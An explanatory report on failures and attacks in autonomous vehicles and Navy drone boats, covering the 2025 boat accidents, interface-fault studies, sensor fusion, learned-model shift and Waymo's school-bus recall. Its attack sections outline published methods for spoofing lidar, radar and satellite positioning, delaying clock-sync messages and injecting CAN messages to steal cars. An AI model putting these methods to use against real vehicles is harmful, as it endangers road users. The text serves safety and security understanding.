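Two accidents in US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 involved boats and autonomy software from different companies. Both involved a boat from BlackSea Technologies, whose Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) is a 16-foot uncrewed vessel. L3Harris and Anduril had each written software that let the GARC operate on its own.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical fault, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

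The following month, a drone boat stalled during another test, and a second one hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Based on the video, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reported that the stalled boat was apparently a Corsair, made by Saronic, and that the one that ran over its foredeck was a GARC.

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, attributes both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between systems on the boats and outside autonomy software. That explanation came from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused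 a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy products, said L3Harris stood behind their "safety, integrity and capability". The pause shows that officials had concerns, but they did not publicly explain it or say that L3Harris's software was at fault.

Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, gives a fuller account of the June accident. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. The towed boat ran L3Harris's software, and its autonomy mode should have stayed off until the boat was well out to sea. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked that mode. Once active, the software required the boat to keep 80 metres from every other object. The boat sped away while still tied to the towboat, whose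 captain could not take control of it. It remains unclear why the towed boat later turned back towards the capsized boat.

An 80-metre separation is a sensible rule in open water, but a boat on a short tow line cannot obey it. The rule worked only if the boat was free to move, and only the lock enforced that condition. One remote message could remove the lock without anyone checking whether the boat was still under tow. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control boats from different manufacturers. Both statements may be true, but neither addresses the missing check. The programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

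Manson's account supports the human-error part of the Reuters explanation. It does not mention a communication breakdown between the boat and the autonomy software or cover the July collision. The claim of a communication failure therefore still depends on the one anonymous source.

Internal Navy documents revealed a separate problem with the link between boats and operators. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), another Reuters report, describes tests in April 2025 in which the satellite service Starlink could not provide a solid connection to many vehicles at once. In its safety report, the Navy also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In August, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen boats adrift for almost an hour. The Navy was relying on a commercial service for uninterrupted control of a whole fleet.

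Both types of boat remained in use. In 2026, the Navy fired live weapons from a GARC in an exercise for the first time, according to Barrett (2026). That July, American forces used three Corsairs to attack the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported.

### How common interface faults are

Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, conducted 20 interviews about mismatches with people who build systems that use machine learning. They defined a mismatch as a problem that was caused by someone's wrong assumption about part of the system and that shared information would have prevented. They collected 140 examples, which involved 232 missing pieces of information in total because a single mismatch could involve several.

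Of the missing information, 36 per cent was about the trained model, 16 per cent about the computing environment it ran in, and 15 per cent about the model's task and purpose. In the first group, the most common complaints were that data scientists had supplied no test cases (17 per cent) or no specification (17 per cent). Information needed to interpret the model's output made up another 14 per cent. One software engineer had never managed to get a description of the components or a reasonable test to run on them.

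A follow-up survey drew 31 responses, 15 of them from the original interviewees. Most respondents rated almost every kind of information as important, but data scientists cared most about accuracy measures, while software engineers prioritized test cases, the model's limitations and the meaning of its output. This could explain why a model can be delivered with little information beyond an accuracy figure.

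The study shows which information goes missing, but not how often that causes failures. The interviewees were the researchers' own contacts, and many kinds of software use machine learning, not only robots and cars. The definition also excludes problems that sharing information could not solve, such as too little training data.

Garcia and colleagues used records of software repairs to examine 499 bugs in Autoware and Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They attributed only 11, about 2 per cent, to misuse of an interface between the system's own components or with outside software. Faulty algorithms caused 28 per cent and incorrect configuration 27 per cent. Some configuration errors are also mismatches, because the category includes compatibility between parts, so 2 per cent is probably too low an estimate of how many bugs come from mismatches.

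Chen and colleagues, including Garcia, extended this work to 1,331 repairs made up to November 2023 and classified them by what the developers had changed. Integration and interaction between modules made up 6.5 per cent of the changes. Adding two smaller categories, inconsistent interfaces and poor matching of software to hardware, brings the total to about 8 per cent. Corrections to how data moves through the software account for another 13.6 per cent, but some of these are within a single module. A reasonable estimate for interface faults is therefore between 8 and 22 per cent.

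That estimate may still be low, because Chen and colleagues included only repairs that changed a single file, and fixing both sides of an interface would usually change more than one. The restriction does not exclude every fault involving several components, though. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns fault-finding in autonomous heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems, where failures often spanned several components even when the repair was confined to one file.

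A much higher figure comes from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install in cars from many manufacturers. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 openpilot bugs, of which 31 per cent concerned the interface with different car models, and no other category was larger. A high share is unsurprising because openpilot's developers have to fit one program to many cars that other companies designed.

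Module integration accounted for 12.4 per cent of the changes in Apollo and 4.6 per cent in Autoware. Chen and colleagues link the difference to Apollo's extensive integration with varied hardware and software. The totals also depend on how a study defines a bug. Zampetti, Kapur and colleagues (2022), for instance, include incorrect interactions between software and hardware in their definition for such machines. All these projects are open source, and the studies count repairs rather than accidents. The figures suggest that interface faults become more common as a system has to work with more outside parts, but they do not establish a rate for commercial robotaxis.

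### How an attacker can use a gap

An attacker can exploit a gap between two components even if neither supplier's code has a security flaw. The attacker only needs to produce an input that the first component handles within its guarantee but that violates the second component's assumption. Checking each component separately then reveals no fault.

Devices on a vehicle's network, for example, often synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages with a master clock, and the usual protocols assume that a message takes equally long in each direction. An attacker who delays messages in one direction by 200 milliseconds shifts the receiving clock by half that amount. A sensor that takes its time from this clock then has the 100-millisecond offset that misplaced an oncoming car by 3 metres. The sensor still measures correctly and the messages can carry valid signatures, because the attacker has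 changed only the messages' arrival times. A system that limits sudden clock changes would resist this attack, unless the attacker increased the delay slowly.

Thieves have exploited a simpler flaw in ordinary cars. Many cars connect their components through a shared network, the CAN bus, where messages carry no proof of who sent them. In some models, the engine controller accepts any message that a valid key is present, because its design assumes that only the key receiver could have sent it. Thieves learned to reach the network's wires behind a headlight and send the message themselves. Security researchers described the method after thieves took one researcher's Toyota RAV4 in London in 2022. Steering a moving car is very different from stealing a parked one, but driving software often sends its commands over similar networks.

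There is much less public evidence of attacks that exploit mismatched assumptions in autonomous systems. The crashes and boat accidents described above had no known attacker. Garcia and colleagues found a clearly identified effect on safety or security in only 5 of 499 bugs, and security improvements made up 0.2 per cent of the changes that Chen and colleagues classified. These low numbers do not prove that such attacks are difficult, because bug reports rarely state whether a fault could affect safe driving, as Garcia and colleagues note, and developers can repair a timing error without asking whether someone could cause it deliberately.

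In the June boat accident, a single remote message removed the lock, and the boat then behaved dangerously by following its normal rules. Anyone able to send a message that the boat accepted could have done the same on purpose, although Manson does not describe how the link checked a sender's identity. Requiring someone to press a button on the boat itself would protect against both accidental and deliberate unlocking, provided that no remote command can override the button.

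## How an error in one component reaches the vehicle's behaviour

A wrong sensor reading causes harm only if it changes how the vehicle moves, and many don't. The tracker may keep following an object through a missed frame, another sensor may supply the right distance, or the error may concern something well away from the vehicle's path. At Tempe the errors affected the vehicle's behaviour because each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the history needed to predict the object's path.

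A false object in front of a car usually has to pass through detection, fusion, tracking, prediction and planning before it affects the brakes, and each stage can stop the error or make it worse. An error in a drone's motion sensors passes through fewer stages. Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes an attack in which a single tone makes the tiny vibrating parts of a gyroscope resonate, so it reports a rotation that is not happening. The software that estimates the drone's orientation uses the reading, the controller corrects for a tilt that does not exist, and the drone becomes unstable.

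### Tracing an error through the vehicle

The System Error Propagation Graph is a diagram for working out which errors affect the vehicle's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues developed it from 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Its nodes represent attacks (such as laser pulses aimed at a lidar), errors (such as detecting a car that is not there) and physical impacts (such as a collision or hard braking). Each arrow between nodes has a condition, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". An arrow can start from several nodes, for example when the camera and the lidar must both fail.

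Each node also has attributes, most of them rated low, medium or high. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, and continuity is how reliably the error persists from one frame to the next. Other attributes are the error's size, its apparent distance from the vehicle, whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time.

An error has the same attributes as the error that caused it, unless a component changes them. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can have at most medium continuity, but a tracker can raise this to high by filling the gaps between detections. An error needs high continuity to cause an error in the prediction stage, and it must appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a collision. An error whose attributes don't meet the requirements for the next step spreads no further along that path.

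Many published attacks are not precise or continuous enough. Weather, lighting and the attacker's ignorance of the vehicle's software all reduce precision, and in one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, misleading a prediction model over six frames was much harder than misleading it in one. Complete driving software also contains safeguards that research set-ups leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that hardly moves. An attack that made a parked car seem about to pull out in a simpler system would therefore probably fail in Apollo.

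An attack that fools one model (model-level success) may not change what the whole vehicle does (system-level success). *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks meant to stop a vehicle from detecting an object. None had a system-level effect when tested in a closed loop, where the vehicle's movements change what its sensors record next. The researchers then designed attacks around the behaviour of the whole vehicle and did significantly better, so the earlier failures were partly due to weak attack design.

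Two experts built each graph by hand and then settled their differences. When 15 security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, at least 90 per cent rated them correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. Such a review can establish that a graph matches a paper, but not that the attack would work on a road. Language models may reduce the manual work. Three models from 2025, all since superseded, produced graphs without errors 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

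Zhang and colleagues also left out end-to-end driving and systems built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. These systems may have no separate tracker or predictor for the graph's conditions to apply to.

### A false car, near and far

Spoofing a sensor means sending it a false signal that it accepts as real. To spoof a lidar, an attacker sends laser pulses timed to look like reflections of the lidar's own pulses. These can make the lidar record points where there is no object, or keep it from recording points from a real one.

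An attacker could try to make a car brake by creating a false vehicle directly in front of it. In the graph for this attack, false points lead to a false detection, which leads to braking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. A real car a few metres away reflects a dense and detailed set of points, which an attacker has to imitate from a limited angle with a limited number of pulses. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable pattern.

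A false car further away needs fewer points, and later components can bring it closer. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and the attacker creates a slower car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, moving at 5 metres per second. In each successive frame, a tenth of a second apart, the false car appears 15 centimetres nearer the vehicle's lane. The tracker links the detections and estimates a sideways speed of 1.5 metres per second. The prediction stage extends this movement. After 1.3 seconds, the false car will have moved 2 metres sideways, enough to enter the vehicle's path, and the 20-metre gap will have closed. To avoid the predicted collision by braking alone, the vehicle must slow immediately at about

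(20 − 5)² / (2 × 20) = 5.6 m/s²,

which is hard braking. The attacker never had to place anything within 5 metres, but did have to keep the false car moving smoothly over many frames. Zhang and colleagues judge this achievable with existing equipment, although they reached that view by analysing published attacks, without trying the full sequence on a vehicle.

The detector still has to accept the false points as a car, and whether it does depends partly on its training. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated lidar spoofing in 195 recorded Waymo drives and tested nine detectors. The false cars stood 15 to 20 metres away, or came within that distance, for about three seconds at a time. Detectors that scored better on ordinary data tended to cope better with missing points, but were more likely to accept a false car.

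The researchers traced this second weakness to a standard training technique, in which developers copy the lidar points of labelled objects from one scene into another to give a detector more examples. This probably teaches the detector to accept a car-shaped group of points even when the surroundings don't support it, and a spoofed car looks much the same. The technique improves the benchmark score an integrator is likely to see but makes the component easier to deceive. *ATLAS* measured only whether attacks fooled the detector, so it does not establish how many of the accepted cars would have caused braking.

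An attacker may be able to deceive a lidar with a mirror instead of a laser. The mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses, so the sensor places points in the wrong position. The experiments in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) deceived real lidars this way, but only on one family of spinning sensors, at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

### Radar and satellite positioning

To spoof a radar, an attacker transmits a signal that imitates the one the radar sends out. The radar may then report a false object or put a real one in the wrong place. A strong enough signal can also hide real objects by overwhelming the receiver. The attack's range is limited because the signal weakens with distance, and making an object appear to move convincingly requires a continuous series of false signals. Automatic emergency braking often depends on radar, so these attacks can affect a system meant as the last defence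 against a collision.

Satellite positioning is vulnerable to a slower kind of attack. The attacker transmits forged satellite signals that match the real ones, gradually makes them stronger until the receiver follows them, and then shifts the reported position a little at a time. Most vehicles limit the effect by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and lidar, but they do not always give each source the same weight. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that waits for moments when the satellite reading can override the more reliable sources, and uses them to push the vehicle's estimated position off the road.

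An error in the vehicle's position affects several components at once, because the software uses that position to place every other object. Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than a metre to the vehicle's position in recorded driving data. In one case, the prediction model forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. Detection and tracking had worked correctly, so a test of either would have found no fault.

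Lidar can also cause position errors. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each lidar scan to earlier scans or to a map, and an attacker can shift the match sideways by adding false points. In real-world tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular matching programs. Such attacks often failed in city streets and buildings, where many distinct features keep the match accurate. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) overcame this by changing the false points over time.

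They also built a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with one based only on the vehicle's motion sensors. If the lidar match shifts the vehicle's estimated position sideways while the motion sensors register no sideways movement, the software can flag the lidar. The defence detected the attacks and reduced the drift. Motion sensors accumulate error, so they cannot replace lidar for long, but a laser aimed at the lidar does not disturb them.

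### When the most certain sensor is wrong

Sensor fusion has to decide how much weight each reading deserves. A standard method uses each sensor's standard deviation, σ, which describes the typical size of its errors. It weights each reading by the inverse of the variance, 1/σ², so that more precise sensors count for more:

fused distance = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose a camera correctly estimates that an object is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. A corrupted lidar reports 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The result is

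(40/16 + 10/0.04) / (1/16 + 1/0.04) = 252.5 / 25.06 ≈ 10.1 m.

The lidar has 400 times the camera's weight, so the camera barely affects the fused distance. The method also gives that distance a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the same as if the two sensors had agreed. In the reverse case, where a real obstacle is at 10 metres but the lidar reads 40, the fused distance is 39.9 metres and the vehicle may drive into the obstacle.

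The arithmetic is correct, and it gives the best weighted average when neither sensor is systematically wrong, their errors are independent, and each standard deviation is accurate. The corrupted lidar violates the first and third conditions. If it had reported a standard deviation of 10 metres, the fused distance would have been 35.9 metres.

Comparing the gap between the two readings with their standard deviations would expose the conflict. If both standard deviations were right, the readings would typically differ by about 4 metres, but here they differ by 30. This check cannot identify the faulty sensor, so the integrator still has to decide what the vehicle should do.

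Learned models make the third assumption harder to satisfy. A detector can learn to estimate its own uncertainty from its training data, but the estimate may be far too low when an input is corrupted or unfamiliar. The detector then passes on a bad measurement with high confidence.

When a single neural network fuses the sensor data, it learns during training how much to rely on each sensor, and engineers have no explicit formula to inspect. Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar fusion model, with lidar data delayed by one second. The model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, even though the camera images were up to date.

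Fusion rules can also discard a correct reading without any attack. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such cases in openpilot, driver-assistance software that combined a camera and a radar to find the vehicle ahead. Except when the car was moving slowly near another vehicle, openpilot's fusion rule discarded the radar reading unless the camera was at least 50 per cent confident that something was there.

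In one simulated crash, a car changed lanes, hit another car and blocked the road. The radar accurately measured the distance to the car, but the camera's confidence that a vehicle was ahead was only 49.9 per cent, so openpilot reported no vehicle and crashed into it. In another simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera missed the cyclist, and again openpilot did not slow down. A well-calibrated score of 49.9 per cent would mean an almost even chance of a vehicle ahead, so it does not justify discarding an accurate radar reading.

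A search program found more than 150 distinct crashes of this kind across two roads and two fusion methods. To confirm that fusion was responsible, the researchers reran each crash under otherwise identical conditions, always using the sensor whose reading was closest to the true distance. They counted a crash only if this change prevented it. No real car could use that rule, because it requires knowing the true distance.

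They then tried a practical alternative rule that gave the radar more influence and checked for vehicles drifting towards the car's lane. It avoided 110 of the 130 crashes found with openpilot's own rule, and 27 of the 52 found with a more sophisticated method. The sensors and detectors were unchanged, so the fault lay in how the software combined their outputs. The researchers tested the new rule only on crashes they had already found, and it may cause others. Always following the nearest radar reading, for instance, could leave a car stuck behind a slow vehicle in the next lane.

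### One object that defeats two sensors

Fusion protects against an attack on one sensor if another still gives the right result and the software uses it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested whether one object could defeat both a camera and a lidar. A sticker changes what a camera records but hardly affects a lidar, whereas an object's shape determines both how it looks in an image and where laser pulses reflect. The researchers therefore used a computer to adjust the shapes of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, until driving software failed to detect them.

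The altered objects were digitally inserted into 100 recorded driving scenes and escaped detection in more than 91 per cent of cases across three types of object and the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware. The researchers also 3D-printed an object and drove a lidar-equipped vehicle towards it. The lidar detector missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both a camera and a lidar, the attack's success rate was 85 to 90 per cent. All 100 simulator runs of Apollo with the altered cone ended in a collision, compared with none for a normal cone.

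These results disproved the assumption that an attacker could not deceive both sensors at once, but each test covered only part of a real attack. The full-size road test used lidar alone, and the collisions took place in simulation. The attackers also had complete knowledge of the fusion software, which helped but was not always essential, since objects designed for one fusion program still defeated another about 75 per cent of the time. They did not try to deceive radar.

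Few studies have tested attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had evaluated only four against it. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found the same imbalance, along with little real-world testing. It also simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack that produced a false object in both sensors, which supports its argument that fusion can itself become a point of failure. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that many attacks on fusion still assume unrealistic access to the model or disturb only one sensor. The small number of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence for or against the security of fusion, because researchers have seldom tried to defeat it and those who succeeded usually had advantages that a real attacker might lack.

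### When more sensors make a vehicle safer

The best evidence on how far a second sensor compensates for a faulty one comes from studies of accidental faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 camera and eight lidar faults in Apollo. They ran 100 traffic scenarios with and without each fault and counted the scenarios in which the fault caused a safety violation.

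| Fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera pointing in the wrong direction | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Overexposed camera | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Electrical noise in the lidar's circuits | 51 |
| Lidar affected by strong light | 65.7 |
| Lidar pointing in the wrong direction | 95 |

A misaligned camera rarely mattered because Apollo took distances from the lidar. When the lidar was misaligned, the camera could not correct the error because Apollo had no other dependable source of distance.

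Violations included running a red light, obstructing other traffic and failing to reach the destination. A search program also chose fault settings likely to cause problems, so the figures do not measure the chance of a crash. Tian and colleagues tried to recreate some of the violations on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average they reproduced about 60 per cent of the camera cases and 80 per cent of the lidar cases.

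Apollo had no backup for some tasks, such as recognising the colour of traffic lights. When a fault gave the camera image a reddish tint, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped. When the tint was yellowish, it classified yellow lights as green and drove on. The lidar could not correct these errors because it does not measure colour. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, instead of by the number of sensors.

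Strong light, by contrast, affected the camera and the lidar together. Tian and colleagues found that this significantly increased the frequency of violations, and they reproduced an average of 92 per cent of the selected cases on the real vehicle. Even a small shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare, this will happen about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

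Learned models can share failures even when their sensors work differently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) trained neural networks to recognize three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions, and found that their errors were not reliably independent. Digits are far simpler than traffic, and the researchers caution that the result does not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Still, an integrator has to measure independence rather than infer it from a list of parts.

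The rule for resolving disagreements also involves a trade-off. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses a real obstacle once in a thousand frames and reports a false one equally often. A vehicle that brakes when any sensor reports an obstacle will miss one only once in a billion frames, but it will brake for false obstacles about three times in a thousand. If two sensors must agree, both rates are about three in a million. An attacker can stop a vehicle that uses the first rule by spoofing any one sensor, so each added sensor is another target. The second rule requires the attacker to deceive two sensors, whether to create a false obstacle or to hide a real one.

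Successful fusion can also conceal a fault. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out that methods that compensate for a degraded sensor do not necessarily identify which one is faulty. A car may then drive normally for weeks with a failing radar and have no backup when its camera fails too. They argue for separate software that diagnoses faults, and have released a toolkit of 94 simulated camera, lidar and radar faults to test such software.

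Another approach is to keep the sensors' data separate for longer. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) contrasts a system that needs all its sensors to build one picture of the road with a system that has separate channels, each able to keep the vehicle driving safely without the others. The second design is more demanding, because every channel must detect everything that matters for safety. Some drone autopilots apply a similar idea by carrying several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to disturb them all. Three identical gyroscopes would protect against a worn-out part, but the same tone could make all three report the same false rotation, and a majority vote would accept it.

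## Learned models in conditions their training did not cover

Extra sensors help little if the model that interprets their data performs badly on the scene ahead. A camera and a lidar can both record an overturned lorry accurately, but the detector may still miss it because nearly all the lorries in its training data were upright.

Distribution shift takes several forms. Situations that were rare in training can become common, as when a company moves its cars from Phoenix to a city with snow. Something new can appear, such as a type of scooter released after the developers collected their data. The right response can also change while the scene looks almost the same, as when cones close a lane the cars use every day.

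### How rare scenes dominate the error rate

Suppose a fraction *p* of the scenes a vehicle meets are unfamiliar to its model. The model's error rate is then a weighted average:

overall error = (1 − *p*) × familiar error + *p* × unfamiliar error.

If one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the model errs in 0.01 per cent of familiar scenes and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, the result is

0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.01% + 0.02% = 0.03%.

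Although the overall error rate is only 0.03 per cent, two-thirds of the errors come from the one scene in a thousand that is unfamiliar to the model. Halving the error rate on familiar scenes would lower the overall rate to 0.025 per cent, while halving the rate on unfamiliar scenes would lower it to 0.02 per cent. Improving on unfamiliar scenes usually costs more, because a developer who relies on ordinary driving has to record about a million scenes to collect a thousand unfamiliar ones.

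The overall error rate also depends on where the vehicle drives. If the operator expands into a city where one scene in a hundred is unfamiliar, the same model's error rate rises sevenfold, to about 0.21 per cent.

When an attacker can choose the scene, the relevant error rate is 20 per cent rather than 0.03 per cent. The attacker may not need to know how the model works internally, only to find out which ordinary things cause errors, such as flashing emergency lights, and put one beside the road. Objects designed to fool a model can raise the rate further.

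The formula simplifies the problem, since familiarity is a matter of degree. Estimating *p* is also hard, because developers are likely to leave out kinds of scenes they have never recorded.

### Bad labels and accidental cues

A model can learn the wrong response to a situation even when its training data includes that situation. People label images for a detector by drawing boxes around objects, and training usually treats everything outside the boxes as background. If they overlook a pedestrian, training penalizes the model for detecting that pedestrian. In 2020, the computer-vision company Roboflow rechecked a widely used set of 15,000 driving images and found errors or omissions in about a third of them, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians.

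Scattered labeling mistakes do limited harm if correct labels greatly outnumber them, but systematic mistakes are worse. Labelers are most likely to overlook pedestrians who are far away, in the dark or partly hidden, who are already the hardest for a driving system to detect. If the same people label the test images, correctly detecting a pedestrian they missed counts as a false alarm.

A model can also learn from a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model trained to copy a driver using camera images that include the dashboard's brake light. The model can learn to brake whenever the light is on. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, but it comes on only because the driver has already braked, so it is useless once the model is driving. A model whose camera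 could not see the dashboard would have to learn from the road.

Codevilla and colleagues described a similar fault in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In recordings of human driving, a car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next. Models learned to associate low speed with staying still, and in simulation some cars stopped and did not start moving again. Tests on more recordings may not reveal either fault, because they contain the same misleading cues.

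### How copied driving goes wrong

A model that learns by copying people can leave the training distribution through its own mistakes. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the verge. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera image is a little less like the training images. This makes another mistake more likely, which can take the car even further from the training data.

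Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations, and a drive lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the model somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T* wrong steps, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

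ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the drive's length. If the model recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number would be only ε*T*.

A model that chooses a steering angle ten times a second and errs once in a thousand steps would make an average of 0.1 wrong choices over ten seconds if it always recovered from each error, and up to about 5 if it never did. Over 20 seconds, the averages would be 0.2 and up to about 20, so doubling the time doubles the first and quadruples the second.

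The square is an upper limit. A car that drifts by a few centimetres can usually still detect the lane and correct its course. But a test on recorded drives cannot measure how well a model recovers, because the human driver's steering, not the model's, determines each new image.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method that addresses the problem directly with corrective data. The model drives, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. They repeat this many times so that the data includes situations produced by the model's own mistakes. The expected number of errors then grows in proportion to *T* rather than its square, if an expert could easily recover from a single mistake.

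In a racing game, a model trained with this method no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. A model trained only on the expert's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were so alike.

Letting a half-trained model steer a real car is dangerous, so developers often create the corrections artificially. Nvidia's engineers reported in 2016 that they mounted extra cameras to the left and right of a car's centre and paired those images with steering that would bring the car back. Waymo's researchers found in 2018 that copying 30 million examples of human driving was not enough to train their model, ChauffeurNet. They added examples that shifted the car from its recorded path, some of which ended in a collision or off the road, and trained the model to avoid those outcomes. Many developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, which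 also exposes a model to the results of its own actions. All of these methods depend on engineers or a simulator producing the right kinds of deviation.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Public information about accidents and traffic violations is seldom enough to identify a training fault. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, on a form that has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left that field blank in three recent reports, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, left it blank in one. Each report describes what the vehicles did wrong, and some explain why, but none mentions training data.

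American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After this release, cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

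By that account, the fault arose from an interaction between prediction and planning. The rule about priority vehicles caused this behaviour only after an update changed the predictions it relied on. Waymo's prediction method may have included a newly trained model, but the company did not say so.

The repair gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. The company said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after Waymo had announced the update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations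 in total, the latest just days earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

In that January incident, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these details as preliminary findings, without a probable cause. The immediate cause was the human assistant's wrong answer, since the car had stopped correctly and asked for help, though better recognition of school buses might have made the question unnecessary.

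On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

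The repair did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the regulator could count later incidents over a longer period. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo's reply is also hard to assess, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a penalty, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and opening a query does not mean it has found the repair defective.

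### Construction zones and flooded roads

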